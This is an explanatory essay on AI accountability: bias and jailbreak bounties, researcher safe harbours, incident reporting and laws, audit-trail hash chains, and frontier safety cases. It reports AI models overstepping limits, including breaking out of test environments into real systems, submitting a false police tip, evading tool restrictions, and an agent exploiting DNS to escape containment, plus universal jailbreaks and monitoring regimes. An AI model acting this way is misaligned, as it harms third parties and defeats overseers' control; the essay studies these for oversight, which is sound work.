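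Other entrants found that the tool tended to crop out elderly and disabled people and Arabic writing, and that it favoured light-skinned emoji. The *Twitter Algorithmic Bias Report*, apparently another entry, tested pictures of homes at different income levels and found that the model favoured cheap rooms but expensive objects. It is hard to say who this harms or how badly, and a reward table based on probability and impact would not settle the question.

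The contest succeeded at finding problems. Within days, and for very little money, outsiders found several biases beyond those that had started the controversy. The contest was a much weaker test of whether a bounty leads to repairs, because Twitter had started moving away from the tool before the contest opened. According to Hi-Network's *Twitter algorithmic bias bounty challenge unveils age, language and skin tone issues*, a spokesperson said the company had mostly eliminated the tool. A company can also be candid about a product much more easily when it is already abandoning it. Twitter seems never to have repeated the contest.

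### Bias bounties after Twitter

The Algorithmic Justice League, an American nonprofit that campaigns against harm from AI, was already studying whether bounties could cover a much broader range of harms. In 2021, Avin and colleagues cited its project and Twitter's contest, and warned that bounties should not shift the burden of finding flaws from developers to the public. The US Department of Defense tried a bias bounty in early 2024, paying members of the public to look for bias in chatbots.

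*The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025), an overview of programmes and research, describes a mathematical framework for both judging submissions and repairing the model. A bounty hunter submits a group of people and a replacement model that makes fewer mistakes about that group. The organiser checks the improvement on data the hunter has not seen. If the improvement is real, the system uses the replacement for members of the group and the old model for everyone else.

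If the group makes up a share *p* of all cases and the replacement lowers the group's error rate by *d*, the overall error rate falls by *p* × *d*. Suppose a model is wrong 10% of the time overall but 30% of the time for a group that makes up a fifth of cases. A replacement that is wrong about that group only 20% of the time would lower the overall error rate by two percentage points, to 8%. If the organiser accepts only submissions that lower the overall rate by at least one point, it can accept at most ten, starting from the original 10%. Each accepted submission also includes a replacement that reduces the errors it reports.

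This works only where the model's output can be compared with a correct answer, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan, and cropping a group photograph has no correct answer. Requiring a minimum improvement also puts small groups at a disadvantage, because even a large reduction in errors for 0.5% of users can't lower the overall error rate by one percentage point.

The overview reports a similar concern from research on harms to queer people. They are a minority of users and may get little attention from bounty hunters, and those who take part may risk their privacy. The same research found that non-technical communities face barriers to entry, and that bounties do little to address the causes of a harm or the question of whether a system should exist. For example, an employer could pay for every bias people found in its hiring software without considering whether software should reject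 candidates.

### Paying people to defeat safeguards

Frontier developers offered bounties for ordinary security flaws before they offered public ones for model behaviour, and they have largely kept the two programmes separate. Anthropic's security bounty still excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and false answers, although the company accepts reports of these by email.

Anthropic was already paying invited researchers to report safety problems in its public models when it announced a more ambitious programme in August 2024. *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* offered up to $15,000 for a "universal jailbreak", a single method that gets a model to answer a set of dangerous questions. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) raised the maximum to $25,000. OpenAI offered the same amount in its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) and *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty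 Program* (2026). In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled the amount to $50,000 and made the programme permanent.

| Programme | What it covered | Top reward | Who could enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2024 | Unreleased safeguards against misuse for weapons and cyberattacks | $15,000 | Invited researchers |
| Anthropic, February 2025 | A demonstration of safeguards on chemical weapons | $20,000 | Anyone |
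| Anthropic, May 2025 | Unreleased safeguards on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | $25,000 | Invited researchers |
| OpenAI, August 2025 | GPT-5's safeguards on biology and chemistry | $25,000 | Accepted applicants |
| Google, October 2025 | Security flaws and abuse in AI products, but not jailbreaks | $30,000 | Public |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | Harmful actions by AI agents and other abuse, but not jailbreaks | $7,500 | Public |
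| OpenAI, April 2026 | GPT-5.5's safeguards on biology | $25,000 | Accepted applicants |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Safeguards on biology in GPT-5.5 (until 27 July) and GPT-5.6 | $50,000 | Accepted applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement |

Anthropic published the most informative results. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months attacking a prototype safeguard. They had to get answers to ten forbidden questions with one jailbreak, and nobody did. The prototype also refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run, so Anthropic developed a cheaper version that refused less and opened it to public attack for a week in February 2025. 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two, and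 Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

The public result is a reason for some caution about the private one. If one person in 339 can beat a system, a group of 183 similar people will still all fail about 58% of the time. The two tests aren't strictly comparable, because they used different versions and different questions, and attackers in the public test got feedback from an automatic grader, which a real criminal would not have.

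Google has mostly paid for more conventional flaws. By October 2025 it had paid over $430,000 for AI-related reports, according to Google's *How we're securing the AI frontier*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reported that Google's new programme that month offered $20,000 for the most serious flaws, or $30,000 with bonuses. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reported that the programme excluded jailbreaks, alignment problems and prompt injections (hidden instructions that hijack a model).

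In its public programme of March 2026, OpenAI (2026) paid for reports of prompt injections that made an AI agent do something harmful or leak a user's data at least half the time. This threshold is sensible because models can respond differently to the same input. OpenAI would consider other flaws case by case if they led directly to user harm and came with "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The requirement for remediation steps would exclude many reports of bias, because the people who submit them can't say what to repair.

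Safety rewards are small compared with security rewards. OpenAI's public safety programme pays at most $7,500 (Briefly, *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*). In November 2026 OpenAI raised its maximum for a security flaw to $172,000, including bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). Outside contests add some money for attacks on model behaviour. Gray Swan's contest offered $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking leading companies' models (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

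### Why bias dropped out

None of the programmes in the table focuses on bias, although Brundage and colleagues put it first when they named the mechanism. This is probably partly because misuse is easier to turn into a contest. A company can write ten dangerous questions and check whether the model answers them, but it would struggle to write a similar test for fairness that most people accepted. This can't be the whole explanation, since some kinds of bias are measurable, and jailbreak contests need judgement too. Four people got Anthropic's model to answer all eight of its questions, but Anthropic decided that two of them had not used a universal jailbreak and that a third case was borderline.

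The companies' own safety policies probably mattered more. Anthropic had promised not to release sufficiently capable models without strong protection against misuse for weapons, under a standard it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It announced the May 2025 bounty as a test of safeguards meant to meet that standard, and it lists a bounty programme among its measures for doing so. The bounty therefore helped Anthropic release a product. No comparable commitment made a release depend on bias, so a bias bounty would mostly have produced bad news.

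Companies may also have feared that reports of bias would embarrass them or support discrimination lawsuits. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it, and both Twitter and Anthropic published unflattering results about their own systems. The 2023 White House commitments are a weaker explanation. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) noted that Anthropic had pledged to make it easier for outsiders to report vulnerabilities, but a general pledge doesn't explain why a company would pay for one kind of flaw and not another.

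### Protection for uninvited researchers

Most people who study AI systems have no invitation from the developer, and some risk losing their accounts. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues pointed out that companies' terms of service prohibited much of the work needed to find safety flaws. They knew of researchers whose accounts OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection or Midjourney had suspended during research in the public interest. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, did this most often, and repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its system plagiarised images. Researchers also worried about lawsuits under American laws against hacking and bypassing copyright protections.

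Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two commitments:

- *A legal safe harbour.* The company would not sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. It would not be the only judge of good faith.
- *A technical safe harbour.* The company would try not to suspend such researchers, and would reinstate any it suspended by mistake. Universities or nonprofits could approve researchers in advance, or the company could run a transparent appeals process.

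In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, avoid harming users and keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

One objection is that criminals could claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues answered that protection would depend on what people did, not who they said they were, and that anyone who broke the rules would lose it. This works well for lawsuits, which come after the conduct in question, but less well for suspensions, because a company has to decide quickly whether somebody asking a model about pathogens is dangerous. Advance approval would help, though it would bring back some of the gatekeeping the proposal was meant to remove.

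Their evidence about the scale of the problem came largely, they acknowledged, from their own experience and informal conversations with colleagues, so it can't show how much research companies had deterred. But the proposal did lead OpenAI, which had read an early draft, to extend its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and academic research on model safety. Peter Henderson was an author of both this paper and the 2020 report, which had not asked for legal protection.

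Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, argued to US policymakers that Congress encouraged protection for security research but not yet for AI safety research. HackerOne, which hosts many companies' bounties, later wrote a standard safe harbour for AI research. It covers tests of model behaviour and attempts to bypass safeguards (HackerOne, *Safe Harbor*), but each company chooses whether to adopt it. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action against researchers and to support them if somebody else does, CyberScoop reported.

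Anthropic has changed its wording less. Longpre and colleagues had criticised Anthropic and Meta for reserving "final and sole discretion" over who was acting in good faith. Anthropic's security bounty rules still contained that phrase in May 2026, although the company now says it will generally presume good faith when researchers follow them.

Researchers also need a way to warn several companies at once, because a flaw in one model is often present in others. When Anthropic investigated Amazon's bypass of Fable 5, every model it tested could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one vulnerability. Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher would tell all the affected developers and publish after an agreed delay. Anthropic says it will never try to stop researchers from reporting similar flaws to other companies, which is necessary for coordinated disclosure to work. But a researcher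 still has to find the right contact at each company and follow its rules.

### Confidential bounties

Brundage and colleagues wrote about public bounties, and warned that even these would provide little assurance without clear policies for handling private submissions. Most bounty programmes for defeating safeguards have been private. OpenAI's biology programme requires a non-disclosure agreement. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but tells them to wait for its written notice. Without a deadline, such as 90 days, a slow company can keep a finding secret indefinitely.

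There is a strong case for keeping the methods secret, since nobody should publish working instructions for getting a model to help with a biological weapon. The case for keeping the results secret is much weaker. A company could safely publish how many people took part, how long they spent, how many succeeded and how long the fixes took. Anthropic published most of this for its February 2025 demonstration, including that somebody had won. OpenAI did not promise to do the same in its July 2026 announcement. If it never publishes the results, its bounty may well improve its safeguards, but outsiders will have no more evidence about them than they would from an internal red team.

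## Sharing AI incidents

In their 2020 report, Brundage and colleagues suggested that companies publish case studies of AI incidents, including those that could have caused harm but didn't, and explain what they had done to prevent a repeat. Other developers could then avoid the same mistakes, and auditors and regulators would know what to ask about.

Companies left to themselves mostly publicise their successes. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) argued that this gave the public, regulators and users a skewed picture of the risks.

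### Why companies stay silent

The company that reports an incident bears the cost in bad publicity, while everyone else gets the lesson for free. A simple game shows where this leads. Suppose two companies have each had an incident that the other doesn't know about. Learning about the rival's incident is worth 3 points, because it helps to prevent a similar one, and admitting to one's own costs 2. The numbers are invented, but any others would do as long as the lesson is worth more than the bad publicity costs. Company A's payoffs are:

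| | Company B reports | Company B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A reports** | 1 | −2 |
| **Company A stays silent** | 3 | 0 |

A does better by staying silent whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both stay silent and get 0, although both would get 1 if both reported.

Anonymous reporting would reduce what A loses by reporting an incident. But even if that loss fell from 2 to 0, A would gain nothing by reporting, so anonymity alone wouldn't give companies a reason to report.

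A company can have a reason to report incidents if a rival's reporting makes its own silence look suspicious. Suppose B reports, and customers and regulators start to ask what A is hiding. If their suspicion lowers A's payoff by 3 points, A gets 0 by staying silent and 1 by reporting, so it reports. But if B stays silent, A is still better off staying silent too. Each company will therefore report only if it expects the other to.

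Events in the summer of 2026 fit this second version fairly well. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic began reviewing its own tests two days later, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives OpenAI's disclosure as the reason. Within a day, Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. It published them on 30 July and urged other developers to carry out similar reviews. In September, OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The two companies may have had other motives, since critics were also calling for more regulation, but Anthropic's account shows that one company's report can lead a rival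 to look for problems it would otherwise have missed.

### What the 2020 report wanted to build

Brundage and colleagues hoped to make reporting less costly with shared infrastructure like that used in cybersecurity. They listed five things that companies would need before they could share non-public information. By late 2026, some of these existed:

- *Protection from undue reputational harm*, for instance by anonymising reports. California's new reporting law provides for anonymised summaries, but most published incidents name the developer.
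- *A trusted neutral third party* that collects private information under a non-disclosure agreement and anonymises it. The nearest equivalent is the Frontier Model Forum, which is not neutral, because the developers founded it and belong to it.
- *A secure online platform*, with encryption and passwords for private incidents. The AI Incident Database is a platform of this kind for public reports only.
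- *Publicity*, so that people contribute to the database and use it. Researchers now use the AI Incident Database widely.
- *Dedicated researchers* who look for patterns. Editors and academics do this, but again mainly with public incidents.

The parts of the proposal that handle public information are mostly in place, but the parts intended to get companies to disclose new information, and so solve the problem in the table, are largely missing.

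### How the AI Incident Database works

The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit funded by technology companies, had already begun a pilot of the database when the 2020 report came out, so the report did not cause it. Jingying Yang of the Partnership was involved in both, co-writing the report and, according to McGregor (2020) in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, sponsoring the database.

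McGregor borrowed from two older systems. Aviation authorities record both accidents, which involve substantial damage or loss of life, and incidents, in which the risk of an accident rose substantially. A small cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an incident, but it counts as an accident if it burns someone. The other system was Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public list that gives every known software flaw a number so that people can be sure they are discussing the same one.

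A report enters the database in roughly four steps:

1. Somebody submits a link to a public document, such as a news story, a trade article or an academic paper.
2. Editors check that it meets the inclusion rule. According to *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025), an AI system must be implicated in causing harm, or in nearly causing it.
3. They decide whether the document describes a new incident or adds to an existing one. Incident 3, the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, already had 18 reports in 2020. Collecting several accounts is useful when people disagree about the cause, as they did about how far technology or human error was to blame for the crashes.
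4. Outside groups can add their own labels, for example by industry or type of unfairness. The Partnership's corporate and non-profit members would have struggled to agree on a single set.

McGregor gave the example of a risk officer at a social network that is about to launch automatic translation. A search for "translate" would turn up a case where software translated "good morning" as "attack them", which led to the user's arrest. The officer would learn that no technology at the time could reliably prevent such mistakes, but that clearly labeling machine translations reduces the risk.

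The database had just over 1,000 reports in 2020. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) counts more than 3,300, from 1,200 source domains, and credits 96 named submitters. There are far fewer incidents than reports, because several reports often cover the same event. The database held 874 incidents on 13 January 2025, when all of them were downloaded for *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025).

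*From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that most of this material comes from news and trade media. Journalists cover some kinds of failure more than others. McGregor used the number of reports about an incident as a proxy for public interest, but acknowledged that heavily reported incidents may be more sensational as well as more damaging. A chatbot that insults a celebrity will probably get an entry, but a lender's model that turns down too many applicants from one neighbourhood may not, because individual applicants cannot see the pattern.

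This makes the AI Incident Database better for learning what can go wrong than for measuring how often it does. McGregor hoped researchers could use it to study how the rate of incidents, such as those involving policing, changed over time. But the number of entries can rise because AI fails more often, because more people use it or because news editors assign more reporters to it. The database usually has no total number of uses to compare incidents against and no access to the system that failed, whereas in aviation the number of flights is known and investigators can examine the flight data.

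### A bigger public monitor and a private channel

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a more automated alternative, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Its software scans news stories and sorts the events they report into incidents, which led to harm, and hazards, which plausibly could have. Automation lets it record many more events than volunteers and editors could, with some loss of accuracy. It also misses failures that no journalist hears about.

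The Frontier Model Forum can cover some of those failures. In March 2025 it announced that its member companies had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier AI. Members can discuss problems they would never describe in public, though competition law limits what rivals may tell one another. Anyone can read a public database without contributing to it, but a closed group can exclude a company that doesn't share information, which partly solves the reporting dilemma.

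The Forum's members keep what they share confidential, which makes it much less useful for verification than a public report with the same content. The lessons may make members' products safer, but a small developer outside the group can't learn from them, and an auditor can't use them to check what a member says about its own record.

### Legal duties to report

The 2020 report predicted that experience with voluntary sharing would inform any later government reporting requirements, but it did not ask for such requirements. Three sets of incident-reporting rules now cover frontier developers.

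| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act, models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What counts** | Death or injury from loss of control of a model, or from theft of or tampering with one; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk | Much the same events as in California | Death or serious harm to health; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment |
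| **Deadline** | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
| **Recipient** | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour reports, law enforcement or another public safety authority | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
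| **What becomes public** | An annual summary, from 2027 | Annual reports by the new office | Nothing routinely |
| **In force** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |

The EU also has a parallel duty for companies that supply high-risk AI systems, such as hiring software, which report to national authorities.

According to Counsel Stack, which reproduces this part of California's *SB 53*, an incident report includes the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as reportable, a brief plain description and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. Members of the public can file reports too. Large developers must also summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally.

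California sets a high threshold for reporting. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and most of the other categories require a death or injury. In aviation terms, California mainly requires companies to report accidents, while the 2020 report also called for sharing incidents in which harm was averted. The clause on deception doesn't require harm, but it excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it.

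Few people will see the reports companies file. CalMatters (2025) reported that the public cannot obtain them through records requests. State legislators and the governor can receive them, but what companies call trade secrets may be redacted. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that it is unclear what consequences a report will have, and that the act doesn't protect outside evaluators from retaliation for making reports themselves. This gap matters because evaluators are among the few outsiders likely to witness an incident.

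Nobody outside government can count the first reports of critical safety incidents in California. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first summary of these incidents as due on 1 January 2027, a year after the duty to report them began. A summary with no incidents could mean that nothing serious had happened, that companies had failed to notice incidents, or that they had read the definition narrowly.

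### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

In October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes incidents that none of these laws seems to have required it to report. Claude models had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had identified had "minimal real-world impact".

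The best-known case happened on 18 July. Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which was about an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, though the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

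The Philadelphia police knew nothing about this until Anthropic told them on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026). They then found the tip in their records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators (statement carried by Fortune). They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The delay was 81 days, not the two months that Bot Mutiny reported. A filter prevented any harm to the investigation, so Anthropic deserves no credit for that.

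The disclosure met several of the 2020 report's aims. Companies that test AI agents on live websites can learn from the gap in Anthropic's instructions, and auditors can ask whether other companies' instructions have the same gap. The disclosure also gave the public a less flattering picture than a product launch would have. Anthropic said it was modifying its training and had switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

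Brundage and colleagues also wanted developers to make sharing incidents routine and to publicise their procedures for doing so. In September, Anthropic had promised a regular process for publishing what it learned about its models' behaviour, with clear criteria for what it would report and when. It presented the October report as part of that effort. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic is following the criteria until they can compare them with what happened inside the company.

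*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* proposed hiding the identity of the company that reported an incident. Anthropic instead named itself and withheld the names of the organisations its models had affected, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. This protected the victims but left readers with less detail about each case. The Philadelphia police identified themselves, so far more is known about their case than about the others.

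### Why sharing can't show that a record is complete

Anthropic's disclosures in 2026 illustrate several ways in which a record of incidents can be incomplete even when a company is fairly open.

A company can miss incidents. Anthropic's July review, for example, missed a fourth break-in. In September, nearly two months after the false tip, Anthropic reported that a wider search had found nothing else as serious. The tip doesn't contradict that statement, because Anthropic considers the October cases significantly less severe, but a reader could easily have thought the search had found nothing else at all.

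The victims of an incident may not notice it either. When Anthropic published its July report, it had reached two of the three organisations its models had broken into, and neither had detected the activity. The Philadelphia police hadn't noticed the tip. Journalists usually learn about incidents from the people affected, so a database built on press reports would probably have missed all of these if Anthropic hadn't disclosed them.

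A company may also know about an incident and decide not to describe it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* discusses a risk report from which Anthropic had redacted an incident. Claude had read the redacted material, judged the incident important and advised that Anthropic could publish it in some form. Anthropic says it discloses such failures partly to prompt other developers to check their own systems, which is difficult if they don't know what happened.

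Incidents can be published with the wrong explanation. In July, Anthropic described the break-ins as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models believed they were in a simulation. Six weeks later, after rerunning parts of the incidents with altered evidence, it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. The first account was more flattering to the company, though Anthropic attributed the error to its wish to publish quickly. Many explanations written under legal deadlines of 72 hours or 15 days will also be provisional, so requiring corrections is almost as important as requiring the initial reports.

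The laws don't ensure that companies report every incident. In California, the 15 days run from when the developer discovers the incident, so a company can avoid the deadline by not looking for incidents. A strict penalty for late reports could also discourage a company from searching old records, unless regulators check how well it searches.

Stronger evidence would have to come from someone who can search the records independently and knows that the logs are complete enough to search. METR's investigation of the break-ins is a step toward this. Anthropic agreed to give METR transcripts from outside the period of the known incidents and to let employees share confidential information with it. If METR searches those transcripts with its own methods and finds nothing new, that will be better evidence that the record is complete than voluntary disclosures are.

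## Audit trails and safety cases

METR can search Anthropic's transcripts for unreported incidents only because Anthropic kept them. In 2020, Brundage and colleagues wrote that AI systems generally lacked traceable logs of how people had defined, designed, built and run them, which left nobody clearly accountable for developers' claims about them. As a remedy, they asked standards bodies to work with universities and industry on audit trail requirements for safety-critical uses of AI, and to publish the results free of charge.

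### What an audit trail records

If a company sells software that decides which X-rays a hospital doctor should look at first, a full audit trail would cover the software's whole history.

| Stage | What the log records | What an investigator could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the software must do, and which uses the company ruled out | Whether the hospital used it for something else |
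| Data | Where the images came from, who labelled them, and what the company removed | Whether the data included enough children |
| Training runs | Code, settings, data version and times, including for failed runs | Which run produced the model now in use |
| Tests | Each requirement, the test for it and every result | Whether the company repeated a test until the model passed |
| Deployment | Who approved the release, and on what evidence | Whether somebody overruled a warning |
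| Operation | Inputs, outputs, errors, updates and doctors' corrections | What the software did with one patient's X-ray |

Developers had already begun to publish model cards, which are short summaries of a model's uses and limits that they write after the model is finished. A log, by contrast, records events as they happen.

Brundage and colleagues pointed to the flight data recorders on commercial aircraft, which capture several types of data every second. Aviation regulators decide what a recorder must capture, and official investigators read the data after a crash, so an airline can't leave out data that reflects badly on it.

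Their other model was IEC 61508, a basic standard for functional safety, meaning the part of safety that depends on equipment doing its job correctly. Many industries, including nuclear power, require it. It expects engineers to be able to trace every safety requirement through the design to a test, so that a requirement without a test shows up as a gap. If the X-ray software must, within a minute, send a doctor any image it can't read, an assessor should be able to find the code that does this, the test of that code and the result.

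Tracing requirements works less well for what a model learns from data. No line of code implements the requirement "find 95% of collapsed lungs". The assessor can only trace it to the training images and a set of test images, and must then judge whether the test images represent the hospital's patients.

### How to tell that somebody has changed a log

A log is weak evidence if the company can secretly edit it after an accident. One protection is a hash chain, in which each entry includes a fingerprint calculated from its contents and the previous entry's fingerprint.

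In a toy version, a company logs how many safety tests its model failed on each of three days. It gives each entry a fingerprint by multiplying the previous fingerprint by 7 (starting from 0), adding 13 times that day's failures, and keeping the last three digits. Later, somebody changes the second entry from 45 failures to 5.

| Entry | Failures | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
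|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 560 | 560 |
| 2 | 45, changed to 5 | 505 | 985 |
| 3 | 12 | 691 | 051 |

If the culprit changes only the number, anyone who repeats the calculation will get 985 for the second entry, not the 505 in the log. If the culprit also recalculates that fingerprint and all the later ones, the log will look consistent. But it will end in 051, and an auditor who wrote down 691 on the third day will know that it was changed. The protection therefore depends on somebody outside the company holding a recent fingerprint.

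With this toy rule, a cheat could easily find other false entries that lead to 691. Real systems use cryptographic hash functions, which are designed to make that practically impossible. In 2017, DeepMind proposed a log of this general kind for hospital data in a project called Verifiable Data Audit. The 2020 report cited the project as a way to build confidence in records of data use.

A hash chain can't reveal an event that nobody logged, or an entry that was false from the start. To check that a log is complete, an auditor has to compare it with something else, such as electricity bills, staff calendars or a separate record of computing power.

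### Standards that arrived late and cost money

The EU's AI Act of 2024 made logging a legal requirement for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes hiring software and many medical devices. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Article 19, the company that supplies a system must keep any logs it controls for at least six months. The company must also give authorities access to those logs on reasoned request. It must keep technical documentation, including signed and dated test reports, for ten years.

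Two standards are meant to turn Article 12 into engineering practice. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, supplies the technical foundation, while a European standard connects it to the Act. Once the EU cites a European standard in its Official Journal, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the corresponding legal requirements.

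| | ISO/IEC 24970 | European standard (prEN 18229-1) |
|---|---|---|
| Stage in mid-2026 | Final draft | Draft open for comment |
| Planned European publication | June 2027 | May 2027 |
| Price | €105.20 for a PDF of the 2025 draft | Draft also for sale |

The German standards institute DIN lists the international standard with a 2026 date, but the version on sale is the 2025 draft. The price from DIN Media, the institute's publishing arm, is trivial for a hospital supplier but may well deter a patients' group that wants to know what the supplier should have logged, an outcome Brundage and colleagues had warned against.

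The draft of ISO/IEC 24970 lists events that should trigger a log entry, such as software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, signs of bias and human interventions. It also sets requirements for third-party access. According to its introduction, developers can't fully know what is important to log until a system is running, and logging can slow the system down.

CEN's draft *AI trustworthiness framework* defines traceability under the Act as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how a system was functioning, in enough detail for an authority to check that it operated as intended. If a system could cause irreversible harm, the draft also requires the company to keep its logs for as long as it takes to identify the harm and find its cause. For a missed tumour, that could be years, so the Act's six-month minimum would be too short.

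The logging duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them, partly because the standards weren't ready. The European Commission's proposal of November 2025 allowed until December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. On the current schedule, the European logging standard would come out about six months before the December 2027 date. The delay will also let more systems avoid the logging rules, because the Act mostly exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers later change the design significantly.

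Standards bodies have partly carried out the 2020 report's recommendation. They are writing detailed requirements, but they charge for them and have not finished the European versions. The report probably had little influence on this work, since CEN wrote its draft in response to a formal request from the European Commission.

### From logs to safety cases

Even a log with millions of entries may not show a regulator whether a system is safe. In a safety case, the developer argues that it is, often using the Claims, Arguments and Evidence framework. An audit trail can supply much of the evidence. Without one, an assessor has little means of checking the developer's facts, much as METR's reviewers had little means of checking Anthropic's in October 2026.

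Safety cases began in the British nuclear industry after a fire at the Windscale reactor in 1957. They later spread to chemical plants, offshore oil, railways and military aircraft. The 2020 report discussed safety cases but didn't include them in its ten recommendations.

The UK AI Security Institute did much of the early work on applying safety cases to frontier models. From 2024 it published templates and sketches, including one for the argument that a model can't give attackers much help. Roughly, the developer lists the ways an attacker might use the model, chooses tasks the attacker would need to complete, and shows that the model fails at them even when skilled testers try to draw out its best performance. A critic can challenge such a case by finding a way to use the model that the developer missed, or by showing that the model could have done better on the tests.

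*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. A safety case written only for products would not have covered the main OpenAI model behind the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, which was a research model that the company had no plans to release.

### OpenAI's rules for training runs

OpenAI's response brought the idea closest to routine use. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that is harder to analyse than an aircraft or a nuclear plant.

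卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes what the documentation should cover:

- *Alignment training.* Staff and AI agents check the training data and repair flawed tasks that would let a model earn rewards by cheating. They also track whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour.
- *Containment.* Several layers of security surround the model, and red teams keep looking for ways out. OpenAI keeps tamper-proof records of what its agents do during training, testing and internal use.
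- *Monitoring.* Monitors should catch nearly all known kinds of misbehaviour. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the training run pauses automatically.

Another member of the team then writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the case and estimating the risk separately. The training team must respond to it. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the heads of research and safety, review the result, and any one of them can stop the run. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors should get enough access to check it. If a new problem might invalidate the case, OpenAI should be ready to pause every affected run immediately.

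In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* extended this approach from training to release. A model and its safeguards must pass one safety review before the model moves from research to staff use, and another before it goes to customers. OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model if the evidence is insufficient, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report.

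The Japanese report also describes an incident that shows why good logs matter to a safety case. On 20 September, an agent in training exploited a faulty setting in DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes. A person began checking three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the job after two and a half hours. Because these times were recorded, a critic can ask what happened during those hours. OpenAI has since promised that jobs will stop automatically when a model reaches the internet, and that model output will end within 35 seconds of a halt order. An auditor could test the second promise by comparing the time of the order with the time of the last output in the log.

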